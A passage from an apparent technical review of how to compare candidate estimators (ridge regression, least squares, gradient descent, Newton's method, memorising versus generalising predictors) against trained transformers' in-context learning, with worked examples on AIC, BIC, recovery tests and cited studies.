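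Other methods use all the data for fitting and charge each model for its parameters. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of data points. Researchers choose the model with the lowest score. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source, while BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models.

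For example, suppose a researcher is comparing two candidates for a network with a single weight. "Fixed ridge" has λ = 0.5, which the researcher worked out in advance from the noise and prior in the training problems. With "free ridge", the researcher chooses λ after seeing the outputs. Ten of the 20 contexts have the sums from context A earlier (Σx² = 5, Σxy = 8), and the other ten have those from context B (Σx² = 2, Σxy = 3). Each implied weight differs from the candidate's by a random normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

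Freeing λ always reduces the total squared error a little. Dividing that reduction by 0.1², the variance of the errors, gives the drop in −2 log L, because −2 log L is the total squared error divided by that variance, plus a constant. Free ridge therefore has the lower AIC if the drop exceeds 2, and the lower BIC if it exceeds log 20, or about 3.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the parameter values the prior allows. A wide prior lowers this average because most of its values fit badly. If every λ from 0 to 2 is considered equally likely, the gap must exceed about 5.3 for the Bayes factor to favor free ridge. If the range is 0 to 20, the gap must exceed about 9.9. Researchers therefore need a prior they can defend, or should at least report how the Bayes factor changes with the prior.

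### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting a fitted value of λ, a researcher can check whether the fitting procedure recovers a known one. This check, called parameter recovery, involves simulating outputs from the estimator with a known λ, fitting the estimator to them and comparing the fitted λ with the known one. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the true and recovered values against each other, because recovery often works in only part of the range. In context A, for example, ridge regression gives a weight of 0.016 with λ = 500 and 0.013 with λ = 600. With errors of 0.01 in the weights, no fit could distinguish these two values of λ, although it could easily distinguish 0.5 from 1.

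A change in one parameter can also offset a change in another. Ten steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 give a weight of 1.04 in context A, and twenty steps of 0.005 give 1.03. Fitting both parameters at once would estimate their product fairly well but each of them badly, so the fit would not justify reporting that the network "takes ten steps."

Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case, because the simulated data come from the model. Successful recovery shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that the network belongs to the family of candidate estimators.

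### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between candidates. The researcher simulates datasets from each candidate, fits all the candidates to every dataset, and counts how often each one is selected. These counts form a confusion matrix. A perfect method would always select the candidate that generated the data.

The table gives approximate results for the two ridge candidates. It is an illustration, calculated from the normal distribution, and involves no real network.

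| Method of choosing | Data from fixed ridge (λ = 0.5): fixed wins | Data from fixed ridge (λ = 0.5): free wins | Data from free ridge (λ = 0.7): fixed wins | Data from free ridge (λ = 0.7): free wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest misfit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AIC | 84% | 16% | 3% | 97% |
| BIC | 92% | 8% | 7% | 93% |

A researcher who chooses the estimator with the smallest misfit will choose free ridge for every dataset, including all those that fixed ridge generated, because free ridge can always fit some of the random error by moving λ slightly away from 0.5. Its smaller misfit is therefore no evidence that it is the right estimator. The penalties prevent most of these mistakes, but they sometimes lead the researcher to reject free ridge when it is right.

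How often this error occurs depends heavily on the parameter values used in the simulation. If the true λ is 0.6 instead of 0.7, AIC correctly selects free ridge for data generated by free ridge about 60% of the time, and BIC does so about 48% of the time. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) reports the same kind of error in models of human decisions. Its fullest model contained all the update rules of two simpler models, and the recovery test often misclassified data from the fullest model as coming from the simpler ones. AIC did slightly better than BIC.

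A confusion matrix gives the probability that a candidate wins if it generated the data, but researchers usually want the probability that the winner generated the data. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If the two ridge candidates are equally likely beforehand, then when free ridge wins under BIC, the probability that it is the source is 93/(93 + 8), or about 92%. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In an example with five models of choice, Wilson and Collins found that the random-responding model always won on data it had generated, but when it won, the probability that it was the source was only 54%. The most complex model won on just 30% of the data it had generated, but when it won, the probability that it was the source was 97%.

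### Flexibility and the bootstrap for mimicry

AIC and BIC penalize a model for the number of its parameters, regardless of what those parameters do. Schultheis and Naidu (2014), in *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, tested methods of comparison on formulas for how memory fades with time t, including (b + t)^(−a) and (1 + bt)^(−a). Both have two parameters and so receive the same penalty, but they produce different ranges of curves. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, object more generally that a good fit doesn't show which results a theory could not have fitted, and that fitting the actual result doesn't support a theory that could have fitted any plausible one.

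In *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) proposed measuring how well two models can imitate each other. As Schultheis and Naidu describe the method, the researcher picks parameter values for model A, simulates a dataset from it, fits both models to that dataset and records the difference in how well they fit. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of differences to expect if A is true. The researcher does the same with data simulated from B, then checks which distribution makes the difference found in the real data more likely.

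In the ridge illustration, the average gap is 1 for data simulated from fixed ridge and about 11.5 for data simulated from free ridge with λ = 0.7. An observed gap of 6 is about seven times more likely under free ridge than under fixed ridge. The two distributions cross at a gap of about 3.4, which becomes the cut-off, compared with 2 for AIC and 3 for BIC. Setting the penalty by simulation accounts for everything that makes one model better at imitating the other.

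The parameter values for the simulations can come from a range fixed in advance or from fits to resampled versions of the real data. Schultheis and Naidu compared the two methods in 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other conditions. Fitting to resampled data did consistently worse, and often worse than choosing the candidate with the smallest misfit. This may be because the fitted candidates can simulate nearly the same data. In the ridge example, if the data came from fixed ridge, fitting free ridge to them gives a λ close to 0.5, so the two candidates' distributions overlap.

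A researcher can use a parameter range fixed in advance to choose the winner, and still follow Wilson and Collins's advice to match the simulated parameters to the fitted ones when judging how much to trust that choice. A recovery test near the fitted values shows whether the candidates can be distinguished in the region where the network appears to lie.

### What changes when the subject is a network

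A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input, so every residual beyond rounding error is a real difference between the network and the estimator. In psychology experiments, part of the misfit can come from people's inconsistency. The network's residuals are therefore worth plotting against properties of the context, such as its length or the size of its inputs. For instance, if ridge regression predicts too small a weight whenever Σx² is large, that pattern is a clue to how the network's algorithm differs from ridge regression.

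AIC, BIC and Bayes factors all need a likelihood, which is the probability of the outputs under an estimator. An estimator that predicts 1.45 gives an output of 1.46 a probability of zero unless the researcher adds an error model. The usual choice is independent normal errors, whose size the researcher has to assume or estimate, as with the error bars on λ. Halving an assumed size makes every difference in log-likelihood four times as large. Independence is also doubtful, because similar queries about one context tend to have nearly the same residual.

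Another problem is that the difference in AIC between two estimators grows with the number of queries, even if their average errors stay the same. Suppose that two estimators, each with one parameter, have root-mean-square errors of 0.100 and 0.101 against the network's outputs. If the researcher estimates the error variance from these misfits, the difference in AIC is 2n log(1.01), where n is the number of queries. This is about 2 for 100 queries and 1,990 for 100,000. A difference of 1,990 looks like overwhelming evidence for the first estimator, though the two are as similar as before and neither may be close to the network. With nearly unlimited queries, any fixed penalty for parameters becomes negligible, and the size of the misfit on held-out contexts is more informative.

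When researchers record only sampled answers, as with many commercial chat models, likelihood is again a natural criterion for comparing estimators, and the psychologists' methods apply almost unchanged.

### Designing contexts that separate the candidates

Working with networks also has the advantage that researchers can run unlimited queries and choose contexts on which the candidate estimators must disagree. Ridge regression and gradient descent can be indistinguishable when Σx² is the same in every context, however many contexts there are. But two contexts with Σx² = 2 and Σx² = 20 are enough to distinguish ridge regression from a single gradient step. With λ = 0.5, ridge regression multiplies Σxy by 0.40 in the first context and 0.05 in the second, while the gradient step multiplies it by 2α in both.

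Researchers should refit the candidates in their simulations before comparing predictions, since a difference that disappears when α changes cannot distinguish between the candidates. They should also start with contexts within the range of the training problems. Outside that range, the network may differ from every candidate, which is a separate question.

*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), which models how learners gain and lose knowledge of related topics, shows how much the inputs can matter. On simulated learners whose practice schedules followed a design derived from the theory, a formula recovered the parameters of a two-topic version to machine precision. With five topics, training recovered the exact graph of which topics depend on which. The model scored 0.717 at predicting answers, compared with an oracle's ceiling of 0.720. On observational data,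 where nobody had designed the schedules, identification failed.

Choosing between estimators takes care even when the outputs are noiseless. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced brain recordings with the activations of known networks and tested whether standard comparisons could identify which network had produced them. Success varied widely and depended on the images they used.

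### Recovery tests in recent work on networks

Recovery tests are still rare in studies that fit known procedures to a network's outputs. The density estimation study included a partial one, applying its kernel fit to a Gaussian KDE and a Bayesian histogram. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) ran more extensive checks in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their task was to find which of four buttons was biased towards red, with a baseline of 25% success from guessing and a ceiling of 67.8% from the optimal strategy. They fitted a model of imperfect Bayesian updating, tested parameter recovery and checked that games simulated from the fitted model reproduced the real behaviour. They also varied one parameter at a time to show that each had a distinct effect.

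The largest recent test reverses the roles and treats networks as candidate models of people. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and adjusted each to predict 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements, using a full matrix of weights to transform its internal representation. They then simulated human-like answers from each network in turn, with realistic noise, and refitted all 20. The network that had generated the answers was the best match less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated answers. Guessing would give 5%, so the method works to some extent, but the errors were systematic. Certain networks repeatedly matched answers generated by others better than the true source did. More data did not solve the problem, because the flexible transformation had removed much of what distinguished the networks.

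Classical estimators should be easier to tell apart because they usually have far fewer parameters than those matrices. This advantage is smaller for a family that gets new parameter values at every context length, as the kernel family did.

All these tests include the true source among the candidates, which a real study can't guarantee. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AUTO-PSYCH, a system in which AI agents propose psychological models and run experiments. The developers removed the true model from the starting list and report that the system reliably rediscovered it, including in tests with four "alien" models designed to be unlike human psychology. Recovery was generally better for the alien models, perhaps because they were simpler. A similar test for networks would show whether a search for estimators can find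 one missing from the starting list.

### A short protocol

A researcher comparing estimators for a network could proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any outputs, write down the candidates, the allowed range of each parameter, the measure of misfit and the largest misfit that would still count as a match. Include a trivial rule, a competent rule with no fitted parameters and at least one serious rival to the favourite.
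2. Simulate every candidate on the planned contexts, add errors of a plausible size and fit all the candidates to the results. If the wrong one often wins, or the fitted parameters are far from the true ones, change the contexts.
3. Record the network's outputs and set some whole contexts aside.
4. Fit each candidate from several starting values, since a search can stop at a solution that is only locally best.
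5. Score the candidates on the contexts set aside, and report the misfit in the units of the output, next to the baselines and the ceiling.
6. Repeat the recovery test with the fitted parameter values and the misfit actually found.
7. Plot the residuals, and let the best candidates run on their own outputs if the task is sequential.

The residuals will often suggest a new candidate estimator. It is reasonable to add it, but researchers should test it on new contexts because it has an unfair advantage on the ones that inspired it. With a network, this takes only some more computation, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit more people.

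## Which estimators match transformers trained on linear regression?

Researchers have proposed least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's method as the algorithm that transformers learn from random regression problems. These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because least squares and ridge regression describe the network's final predictions, while gradient descent and Newton's method describe how it might compute them.

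### Least squares

Garg and colleagues compared the errors of their 12-layer transformer with those of OLS and two cruder methods. One averaged the labels of the nearest inputs, and the other estimated the weights by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. On a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1, the transformer came close to OLS at every context length, and the cruder methods did far worse. With 20 examples for 20 weights, OLS has no error and the transformer's error was 0.02. The transformer's error fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples.

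With fewer than 20 examples, the data determine only the part of the weight vector that lies in the span of the inputs. Garg and colleagues measured the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which equals the weight vector for a linear predictor. The gradient pointed almost exactly along that part of the true weight vector, as it does for OLS.

Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree, but that can't happen here. For these noiseless problems OLS is the Bayesian predictor. If m is its prediction, f is the network's and y is the true label, then

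E[(f − y)²] = E[(m − y)²] + E[(f − m)²]

The last term is the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of OLS. A network whose error is close to the minimum must therefore predict nearly what OLS predicts, whatever algorithm it uses. The match shows that training succeeded, but it provides almost no evidence about the algorithm.

A small fixed ridge penalty could explain the transformer's error of about 0.02 with 20 examples, but not also its error of 0.0006 with 40. When there are as many examples as weights, there is usually one direction in which the inputs barely vary, and even a small penalty distorts the weights there. A rough calculation shows that λ = 0.02 would leave an error of about 0.02 with 20 examples, but only a few millionths with 40.

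### The effects of noise and depth

Akyürek and colleagues directly compared the predictions of their main transformer, which had 16 layers, with those of several estimators, using problems with eight weights and contexts of 40 pairs. The squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of OLS, divided by the number of weights, was below 0.01 at almost every context length. The transformer's predictions were further from those of nearest neighbours, a single step of gradient descent, and one pass through the examples with a gradient step on each.

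They then added noise to the labels and varied both its variance, σ², and the variance of the weights, τ². In every combination, the ridge penalty that best matched the transformer was σ²/τ², the value that makes ridge regression the Bayesian predictor. This value follows from theory, so the match did not depend on a tuned parameter. But successful training should again produce this match.

Networks too small to reach the optimum reveal more about the method they use. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on noiseless data. With one layer, the best match was a single step of gradient descent, but the fit was poor. With two to four layers the best match was ridge regression, and with eight or more it was OLS.

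The ridge phase is hard to interpret. Without noise, the correct λ is zero, so these networks were shrinking the weights when they should not have been. A network could do this by penalising large weights or by running an iterative method and stopping too soon. Ridge regression and gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early both shrink the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least. Akyürek and colleagues' candidates include one step of gradient descent on the whole context but not several, so the comparison could not separate the two explanations.

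They also varied the hidden size, which is how many numbers the network stores at each position. Predictions resembled ridge regression from a hidden size of 16 for eight weights and 32 for sixteen. The trained networks had therefore probably found something more economical than the construction that has to store a whole matrix. (Probes of the network's internal activations gave separate, preliminary evidence about the steps.)

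### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proposed that each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent. They worked mainly with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one.

In their construction, each position holds an example's input and label, and the query's position holds its input and a label of 0. The layer then changes the label at every position j:

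yⱼ ← yⱼ − 2α Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the examples. This is linear attention, with xᵢ·xⱼ as the score and yᵢ as the information carried across. But 2αΣyᵢxᵢ is also the weight vector after one gradient step from zero. The layer has therefore subtracted the new prediction from every label, and the next layer can apply the same rule to what is left. The network updates the data and never needs to store a weight vector.

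For example, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), a query of 3 and α = 0.05, the three labels start as 2, 3 and 0. After one layer they are 1.2, 1.4 and −2.4, and after two they are 0.8, 0.6 and −3.6. Reversing the sign of the query's label gives predictions of 2.4 and 3.6. These equal the query times 0.8 and 1.2, the weights after one and two steps of gradient descent.

To test whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer and compared its predictions and sensitivities with those of one gradient step. Sensitivity here means how a prediction changes when the query changes slightly. The cosine similarity of the sensitivities reached 1, meaning the vectors pointed in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but the predictions also agreed, which rules out a difference in scale.

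One step of gradient descent does match a trained linear attention layer, but the architecture allows few alternatives. The layer's prediction can depend on the context only through Σyᵢxᵢ, Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and Σyᵢ². Reversing the sign of the hidden weights reverses the sign of all the labels and the correct answer but leaves Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and Σyᵢ² unchanged, so terms that use them can only add error. Because the inputs also have no preferred direction, the best remaining predictor is x·Σyᵢxᵢ times a constant. This is one gradient step from zero, and training only has to find the step size. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that this solution is optimal for one such layer.

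*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) extends the theory to preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a suitable matrix evens out progress across those directions. A single layer learns this matrix during training and uses the same one for every context.

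One gradient step is a poor estimator, even with the best step size. With 20 weights and 40 examples, its error is about 0.34, while the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained scored 0.0006 on the same scale. The averaging method they used as a crude baseline was also one gradient step, with a slightly different step size.

Deeper linear networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and their sensitivities no longer matched those of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found a closer match in a variant they named GD++, which also transforms every input at each step:

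x ← x − γXᵀXx

Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, the transformation multiplies the inputs by 0.6 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, so the sums become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, which helps because gradient descent is slow when the ratio is large. This correction is computed from the context, unlike a fixed preconditioner.

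### Does this explain language models?

*Gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the one-layer result but argues that little follows from it about models such as GPT, mainly because the result relies on linearity. Language models use softmax attention, and when von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax layer, its sensitivities did not fully match those of gradient descent. The symmetry argument above supports this objection, since it works only because a linear attention layer can compute so few functions of the context.

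The author also suspects that von Oswald and colleagues searched for an algorithm until they found one that fitted. GD++ is not a standard method, and it has free parameters that ordinary gradient descent lacks. One extra parameter gives limited freedom to fit the outputs, but a candidate added after the first one failed still needs to be tested on new contexts or new networks.

Another objection is that even a complete account of the regression network could leave most of a language model's in-context learning unexplained, because the tasks differ. Suppose a language model is given several questions about capital cities with their answers, followed by a question about Germany. It has already learned in training that the answer is Berlin, and the examples mostly lead it to answer the question instead of, say, continuing with more questions. In the regression task, the context contains all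 the information about the hidden weights, and the network has trained only on such problems.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests a pretrained model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on linear regression problems and compares its mean squared error with those of one gradient step and GD++. Equal errors would be weak evidence of a shared method, because the equation that turned Garg and colleagues' comparison of errors into a comparison of predictions holds only when one of the two predictors is optimal, and a single gradient step is far from optimal.

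### Newton's method, layer by layer

A deep network that solves the task must match OLS at its output, so Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, examined predictions from its intermediate layers. They trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on the same problems as Garg and colleagues. After freezing it, they trained a new linear readout for each layer to predict the label from that layer's activations. The readouts gave 12 predictions for each query, which became more accurate from layer to layer.

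They compared this sequence with gradient descent and with the iterative Newton method. With S = XᵀX, the Newton method improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

The weights after k iterations are MₖXᵀy. In the example with one weight, S is 5 and Xᵀy is 8. Starting from M = 0.1, the Newton method gives successive values of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.594 for the weight, while the first four steps of gradient descent gave 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. The Newton method squares the relative error at each iteration (½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256), while gradient descent halves it.

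The Newton weights here are exactly those of gradient descent after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. This holds with any number of weights if the Newton method starts from M = 2αI. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, which changes the values but not the squaring. A later step of gradient descent may therefore fit a single layer's prediction as well as a Newton step does, so the two methods can be distinguished only by how fast the predictions improve across layers.

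Fu and colleagues matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient descent steps, that gave the predictions most similar to the layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose linearly, by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers each made as much progress as hundreds of steps. This could not happen if each layer performed one ordinary gradient step.

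They repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer performed like 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before. The directions changed at random from one context to the next, so no fixed preconditioner could have corrected for them. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because it rules out both ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with a preconditioner learned in training.

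BFGS, which builds its estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also matched the layers along a straight line, so the match does not single out Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They conclude that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In a later footnote, they report that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at a second-order rate. If that variant counts as gradient descent, the disagreement is largely about names.

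### How much freedom did the layer comparison have?

The new readouts are one source of flexibility in the fit. The original network had a readout only for its last layer, and training did not require the earlier layers to hold a prediction. A readout trained on layer 5 finds the most accurate prediction that a linear function can extract there, which the network may never use. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued, about similar work on language models, that each layer builds more useful features than the last, so separately trained readouts should improve with depth in almost any network.

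Two details of the study partly answer this objection. Fu and colleagues trained the readouts to predict the labels, not to imitate Newton's method, so the similarity was not built in. They also ran the comparison on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes its input in sequence, and found that the LSTMs' predictions did not improve across layers. Improvement is therefore not automatic, although the LSTMs were also much worse at the task. The commenter suggested a stricter test that uses the same readout at every layer, which would succeed only if the network kept its running prediction in a consistent form.

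Matching step counts adds more freedom. Any sequence of predictions that approaches OLS will match later and later iterations of any method that also approaches OLS. High similarity at the best-matching iteration is therefore weak evidence, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent scores similarly at later layers. The straight line is better evidence because it replaces a separate step count for each layer with a starting point and a slope. But it covers only about seven layers, and the researchers chose that range after seeing the results. They attribute the flattening in the last layers to convergence.

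Their main similarity score also overstates how closely two methods match. It is the cosine similarity between the two methods' errors over contexts of one to 40 examples. With fewer than 20 examples, even the best predictor makes large errors, and any two methods close to OLS share them, which raises the score for every reasonable candidate. A second score, based on the implied weights, showed the same trends. The squared difference between the two predictions, reported separately for each context length, would show more clearly how close the match is.

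### What constructions prove

Many papers in this dispute include a constructive proof, which gives parameters that make a transformer carry out a particular algorithm. Bai and colleagues (2023) gave constructions for least squares, ridge regression and the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. They also showed that a transformer can choose its ridge penalty by picking the one with the smallest error on validation examples. Such proofs show that a transformer can run an algorithm, but not that training finds the parameters. Because they exist for so many algorithms, they also can't be used to determine which one a trained transformer runs.

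The trained transformer does not implement the construction by Fu and colleagues, which performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers: three to set up the calculation, one for each iteration and five to read out the prediction. A 12-layer transformer built this way could perform four iterations, but the trained one performed like 21, which would take the construction 29 layers. The construction also uses a simpler kind of attention than the trained network. An earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues (2023) needed 13 layers per iteration, so these counts reflect how efficient the known designs are and don't limit what training might find.

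A design from 2026 avoids iteration altogether. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considers a line with one input and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. Attention can multiply and add, but this formula also needs a division. Hagiwara obtains it from layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation.

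The network has two layers and stores four numbers at each position. The first layer calculates the averages and subtracts them from the data. The second produces a list of the form (V, c, −c, −V), where c is a very small multiple of C(x − x̄). The standard deviation of this list is almost exactly V/√2, so normalisation divides c by V and multiplies it by √2. For instance, it turns (2, 0.003, −0.003, −2) into about (1.414, 0.0021, −0.0021, −1.414). The output layer then scales the result back up.

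This design was accurate only for long contexts because the averages included the query, with its placeholder label of 0, along with the real examples. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), adds a mask that leaves the query out. Both papers also train networks with a penalty that pushes most parameters towards zero. The earlier design only partly explained the trained network, while Hagiwara reports that the network in the follow-up uses the masked design, apart from parameter differences that don't change the output.

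That goes further than a construction alone, but the conditions favoured the result. The networks learned from the least-squares predictions instead of the noisy labels, the penalty rewards compact solutions, and with one input, inverting a matrix is a single division. The experiment shows that training can produce a closed-form solution, but not whether it does so with 20 weights and ordinary training.

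*Ordinary Least Squares Is a Special Case of Transformer* (Tan and Zhao, 2026) makes a stronger claim, which its construction does not support. The paper calculates the parameters of a linear attention layer from a dataset's inputs and labels, and shows that the layer then gives the OLS predictions for that dataset. But these parameters already contain the OLS weight. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), the construction uses a matrix L, here the single number 0.632, and an output weight of 2.53, and their product is the OLS weight, 1.6. Given new examples that follow a different line, the layer would not learn the new weight from their labels.

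Tan and Zhao's training experiment has the same limitation. It uses one dataset, generated from y = 2x with a little noise, and fixes every part of the network by formula except one number, which converges to the predicted value. They also describe a version that uses the labels in the context and does learn from new examples. It multiplies Σyᵢxᵢ by a fixed matrix from training, so it is one step of preconditioned gradient descent. It equals OLS only when the new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs.

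### Recent evidence from training

Some newer studies control what the network learns from and examine which algorithm results. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) uses transformers that write out intermediate estimates of the regression weights before giving a final one. Trained on the successive estimates of a gradient descent "teacher", these networks learned multi-step gradient descent, as earlier work had found. The researchers then continued training with the true weights as the target, and the networks switched to the heavy-ball method, which converges faster.

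The heavy-ball method adds a fraction of the previous step to each gradient step. In the one-weight example, a fraction of 0.1 gives weights of 0.8, 1.28 and 1.49, compared with 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 for ordinary gradient descent. The networks followed gradient descent while they were trained to match it, but stopped when they were trained only for accuracy. This makes it less likely that transformers use plain gradient descent by default, though a network that writes out each step may behave differently from one that computes the answer in a single pass.

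*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) finds another variant, normalised gradient descent, in the related task of predicting one of two classes. In this variant, the size of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient.

The gradient descent and Newton readings both remain in use. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites both the result that trained linear transformers implement preconditioned gradient descent and the evidence that transformers can carry out Newton-type methods. The two readings are compatible because they concern different networks. A single linear attention layer can do little better than one gradient step, while a deep transformer has the capacity for faster methods, and training favors them. Either reading may also hold only near the training distribution, since *Towards Learning High-Precision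 Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a trained 12-layer transformer was brittle on unfamiliar labels where gradient descent was not.

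## What if a network mixes strategies or changes them during training?

The regression transformers discussed so far received a new weight vector with every training problem. If training instead reuses a limited set of weight vectors, a network can do well either by identifying which of those vectors produced the examples or by estimating the weights from the examples alone. Networks trained like this often move from one strategy to the other, and partway through, their outputs can match an average of what the two strategies would produce.

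### Memorising and generalising predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed number of weight vectors from a normal distribution before training. Each vector defined a task, and every training sequence used one of these tasks, chosen at random, with new inputs and label noise. They then tested the network on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

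This set-up has two natural Bayesian predictors, which differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor gives equal prior probability to each training task and none to anything else. If the training tasks have weights v₁, v₂ and so on, its estimate is

w = Σ pᵢvᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − vᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum inside the exponential runs over the context. The generalising predictor uses the whole distribution that the tasks came from as its prior. Here that distribution is normal, so the predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ².

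In the earlier example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), suppose the noise variance is 1 and the only training tasks have weights of 1 and 2. Their total squared errors on the context are 2 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, so the memorising predictor's estimate is 1.62. The generalising predictor's estimate is 1.33. If each point appeared ten times, the estimates would be 1.99 and 1.57, while least squares would still give 1.6. With more data, the memorising predictor moves away from the least-squares estimate because its prior rules out 1.6, and it settles on the nearest training task, which has a weight of 2.

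On the training tasks, though, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error. A network that matches ridge regression does not reach that minimum, so the match is more informative here than for networks that never saw a task twice.

### The task-diversity threshold

The main transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained had eight layers and solved problems with eight weights. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it performed like the memorising predictor, accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

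This could have happened because the network had too little training to memorise so many tasks. To check, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra data moved the network towards the memorising predictor. Above a point somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, it moved the network towards ridge regression instead. They call this point the task-diversity threshold. It was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or longer training.

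They also considered whether the transformer had memorized the training tasks imprecisely. To model this, they gave the prior a small bell curve around each training task instead of a single point, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this smoothed predictor.

The threshold varies with the setup. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, and fell when training penalised large parameters. The variety of the tasks also matters, not only their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both across 480 networks and reports that generalising to very different tasks required training tasks spread over an angle of about 120°, whatever the network's depth.

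### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues needed four candidate algorithms for a related task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

Their candidates differ in what they count and how they use the counts. A unigram strategy counts how often each state has occurred, while a bigram strategy counts transitions between states. A retrieval strategy uses the counts to estimate which training chains probably produced the sequence, then averages those chains' transition probabilities. An inference strategy computes a prediction directly from the counts. For example, with only two states and the sequence A B A B A, unigram inference gives B a probability of 2/5. Bigram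 inference adds one to the count of each possible transition, which gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.75.

Park and colleagues first separated the strategies with two tests that involve no fitting. Shuffling a sequence destroys its transitions but keeps its state counts, so a large change in the predictions indicates a bigram strategy. To detect retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains. The two tests divided the combinations of training time and number of chains into four regions, and comparing the network's predictions directly with the four formulas supported this division. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later traced a circuit for each strategy.

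Near the borders between regions, no single strategy matched the network's outputs. Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of all four strategies, using non-negative weights that summed to one, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, the largest weight went first to unigram inference and then to bigram inference. After about 1,000 training steps, the weight began to shift slowly to bigram retrieval, which improved the network's predictions on the training chains but made them worse on new ones. Researchers call this temporary ability to handle new tasks transient generalisation.

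The fit used separate weights for every checkpoint and every number of chains, so a close match alone is weak evidence. Predicting the error on new chains is a better test. Park and colleagues fitted the weights only to sequences from the training chains, and those weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise during training. The strategies differ far more on new chains than on training chains, so wrong weights would have predicted that error poorly.

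### A score for the position between two predictors

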